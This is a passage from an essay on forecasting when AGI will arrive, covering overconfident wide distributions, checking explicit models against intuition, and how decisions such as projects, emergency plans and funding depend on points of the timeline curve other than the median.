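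A wide distribution can still be overconfident. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who reasons that our species has already taken at least 50,000 years to build AGI, so it will probably take about as long again. Her distribution is extremely wide, but if its median is 50,000 years and the hazard rate is constant, it gives AGI only a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which most people would call overconfident. She can admit that she might be wrong and still not know whether to move her median earlier or later. A wide distribution is a sensible default for someone with no special knowledge, but they still have to justify its median.

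Another compromise is to publish an explicit model and use intuition to check it. When forecasters judge intuitively, they can draw on everything they know, including factors that nobody wrote into the model. For example, if a model gives nearly the same date for a superhuman coder after the starting time horizon is cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a forecaster can see without any calculation that something is wrong.

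A forecaster may adjust the model until it matches her intuition. Yudkowsky suspected this of the Open Philanthropy report, which used an estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power required. He joked that such adjustable figures had allowed it to reach 30 years. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down her intuitive date before she runs the model. If the dates differ, she should look for a factor that either her intuition or the model leaves out. She should search just as hard when they match, or she will find only the errors that produce dates she dislikes.

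### When the exact median matters

Many decisions depend on some other point on the curve. Suppose a project needs T years to pay off and is worthless if AGI arrives first. The alternative pays off immediately, but is worth only a fraction c as much as the finished project. The project is the better choice if

1 − F(T) > c

where F(T) is the chance that AGI arrives within T years. If the alternative is half as valuable, the choice depends on whether the median is more than T years away. If it is a fifth as valuable, the choice depends on the 80% date instead.

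The table compares two forecasters who each assume a constant hazard rate. One's median is 12 years away and the other's is 24.

| Years the project needs | Expected value left, median 12 years | Expected value left, median 24 years | Better choice if the alternative is worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 87% | Project for both |
| 10 | 56% | 75% | Project for both |
| 20 | 31% | 56% | They disagree |
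| 30 | 18% | 42% | Alternative for both |

One forecaster's median is twice as far away as the other's, but they disagree only about the 20-year project. Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

Emergency planning depends even less on the median. A government could spend $1 billion on a plan that would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrived next year. The plan is worth buying if the chance of AGI arriving next year is above 2%. The two forecasters put that chance at 5.6% and 2.8%, so both should favor buying the plan.

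Choices that take decades to play out are more sensitive to timelines. One commenter who works on preventing an AI catastrophe wrote that they would have another child if they returned to a 30-year timeline, and would have had none if they had held a ten-year timeline three years earlier. For someone in that position, it matters a great deal whether AGI is 10 years away or 30, but probably not whether it is 28 or 30.

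Funders can allocate money badly even if they all have the right timeline. Benson-Tilsen describes a group who correctly agree that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. If each of them pays for only the few projects at the top of its own list, all the money goes to projects that help within ten years, and projects that would help in 30 years get nothing. To avoid this, each funder needs to know what the others are already paying for, and a more exact median would not provide that information.
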